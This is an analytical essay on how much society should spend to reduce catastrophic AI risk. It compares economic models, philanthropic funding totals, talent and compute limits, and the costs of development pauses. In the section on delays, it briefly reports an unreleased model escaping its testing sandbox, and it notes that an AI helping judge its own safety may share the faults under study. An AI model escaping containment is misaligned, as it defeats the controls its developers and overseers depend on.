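Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. In the baseline the risk is 1 percent, it arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. If society spends G years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is therefore

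1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^G)

If a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, typically because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

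Shulman and Thornley examine a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million and discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years gives a benefit of $646 billion. With less cautious assumptions, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. On the cautious figures, the package's $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it had about one chance in 65,000 of preventing such a catastrophe.

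Both models imply that governments should spend far more than they do now, but the models differ on how much the spending would reduce risk. In Jones's baseline, spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years, or about $3.1 trillion, reduces the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of 0.1 to 0.5 points for $400 billion, which would make each dollar about 20 to 120 times as effective. The packages cover different dangers, which may explain some of the gap, but neither estimate is based on evidence about past spending on AI safety.

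Jones's results that recommend spending nothing also depend on how the formula relates spending to risk reduction. In that formula, the first $1 billion removes about 0.002 percent of the removable risk, whereas in the log-uniform example it has a 25 percent chance of solving the problem. If the extinction risk is only 0.1 percent, a tenth of the baseline, Jones's model recommends spending nothing. Yet removing half of that risk would still be worth 6 percent of a year's GDP, or about $1.9 trillion, and the log-uniform example would justify committing about $200 billion.

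At Jones's baseline risk, success would be worth about $19 trillion. V / 9.2 then exceeds the $1 trillion at the top of the range, so the log-uniform example would justify spending the whole trillion, which over ten years is $100 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. Even with a 90 percent chance that no sum was enough, the example would justify about $200 billion in total. Spending much more than the $10 billion in Shulman and Thornley's footnote would therefore be justified even if we greatly doubted that alignment was possible, but spending several percent of GDP would be justified only if, as Jones assumes, each extra trillion still helps.

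Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. This caution applies to both models. It hardly matters for a $10 billion programme, but it could matter a great deal for one that costs a tenth of national income.

### What funders spend now

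Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform that itself makes grants, gives the best overview of philanthropic spending. Its figures come to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
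| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

The total for 2026 is probably too high. Some grants appear twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. By 1 November, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed $287 million for the year, although they omit at least one grant of $160 million. The OpenAI Foundation had not yet published its grants for AI resilience. Much of the money goes to policy, training and security, so the sum for alignment research alone is smaller.

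Governments and companies don't seem to publish comparable totals. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but that includes contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. In the United States, two federal research agencies offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each through the AI Forge programme. NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

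These gaps weaken claims about how underfunded the field is. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, converts Jones's results into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year and concludes that spending is more than a thousand times too low. The lower figure is 1 percent of GDP, and the upper one, at 8 percent, should be about $2.3 trillion. One percent of GDP is about 550 times the philanthropic total for 2025 and 170 times the total expected for 2026. Including company and government spending would lower these ratios by an unknown amount.

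### Whether money is the constraint

The log-uniform model measures effort in dollars, which assumes that twice the money buys twice the work. In a follow-up on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt notes that this can fail because only a limited number of people are willing to work on a given problem. If philanthropic funding tripled in a year, as it may have in 2026, the model would predict another 12 percentage points of probability. If research only doubled, the gain would be 7.5 points, and the rest of the money would go on higher salaries and prices.

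The grant records suggest that small projects lack money while large funders lack organisations to give to. One fund described by Manifund, grantmaking.ai, had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. Coefficient Giving has called for people to found new AI safety organisations, with potentially $200 million or more available to those that grow, probably because too few existing organisations could use that much money.

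Computing power is scarce as well. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it was short of capacity. When capacity is that tight, more computing power for safety means less for customers or research, however large the safety budget is.

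Time may be the hardest limit. An alignment method is worth much less if it arrives after the systems it was meant to control, whereas a fusion reactor that arrives ten years late is still useful. Ten research teams can explore more ideas at once than one can, but they can't always finish a sequence of experiments ten times as fast. Money spent early can therefore buy more than the same sum spent near the deadline.

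### Costs that appear as delay

Safety measures can also delay a developer's work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the decision to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack skills. When some of the work resumed, the largest planned training run remained on hold, and chief executive Sam Altman expected the pause to affect later releases.

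A second pause, of training and evaluation for the most capable models, lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra during this pause, and its head of safety systems said the model “didn't quite meet the bar” (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Governments can also impose delays. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with each customer approved individually (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

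None of this appears in a safety budget, but a rough calculation suggests it can cost as much as the research. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second. If a two-week pause delayed that growth by two weeks, revenue would be about $150 million a quarter lower while the company stayed behind schedule. Over a year that is $600 million, slightly more than all the philanthropic grants of 2025. The true figure could be much smaller, since the pause covered only part of the training and new models aren't the only source of growth.

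It is also hard to know how much delay to count as a cost of safety. Some readers whom Liu quotes suspect that a company could blame safety for a training run that had gone badly for other reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

The benefit of a delay depends on what competitors do. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each expects the others to carry on and so sees little gain in slowing down alone. Siddiqui reports that Altman has raised the idea of a joint pause, though agreement with rivals may be difficult.

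A government considering requiring such pauses should count lost income and delayed benefits to users as social costs, but not include them in its budget.

### Cheaper research and harder problems

AI systems can now do part of the research, and the price of using a model of a given ability keeps falling. On the log-uniform scale, a tenfold fall in the cost of research raises a fixed budget's chance of success by up to 25 percentage points. This gain disappears if more capable systems also make alignment ten times harder.

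Falling prices are also a reason to wait. Cotton-Barratt's follow-up compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it for a year. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, the interest rate is i, and the next dollar has a k / z chance of success after total spending of z, the funder should spend until

z = kB / i

With k at 1/15 and the interest rate i at 3 percent, the best total is about 2.2 times B. Cotton-Barratt adds that i should include changes in the cost of research. If that cost halves every year, a dollar held for a year buys about 2.06 times as much research as a dollar spent now, so i is 106 percent and the best total falls to about 0.06 times B, about one thirty-fifth as much.

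The alignment problem changes over time, which weakens this calculation as an argument for postponing work on it. If the difficulty doubles while the price halves, a funder who waits gains little but the interest, and may miss the deadline. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives logarithmic returns from the assumption that a problem's tractability doesn't change as spending grows. Rapid progress in AI makes that assumption doubtful, since it could make alignment either more or less tractable.

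The savings are also likely to be uneven. Older models quickly become cheaper, but alignment researchers need to study the newest and most capable models. AI systems can propose methods faster than people can check them, and a system that helps judge its own safety may have the faults researchers are looking for. As routine research becomes cheaper, careful checking may account for a larger share of the cost.

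A funder can respond by buying different things at different times. Routine coding and experiments will probably be cheaper next year, so it makes little sense to buy large amounts of them in advance. The case for spending early is strongest for training researchers, building organisations and developing tests of success, because these take years and late funding can't replace them.
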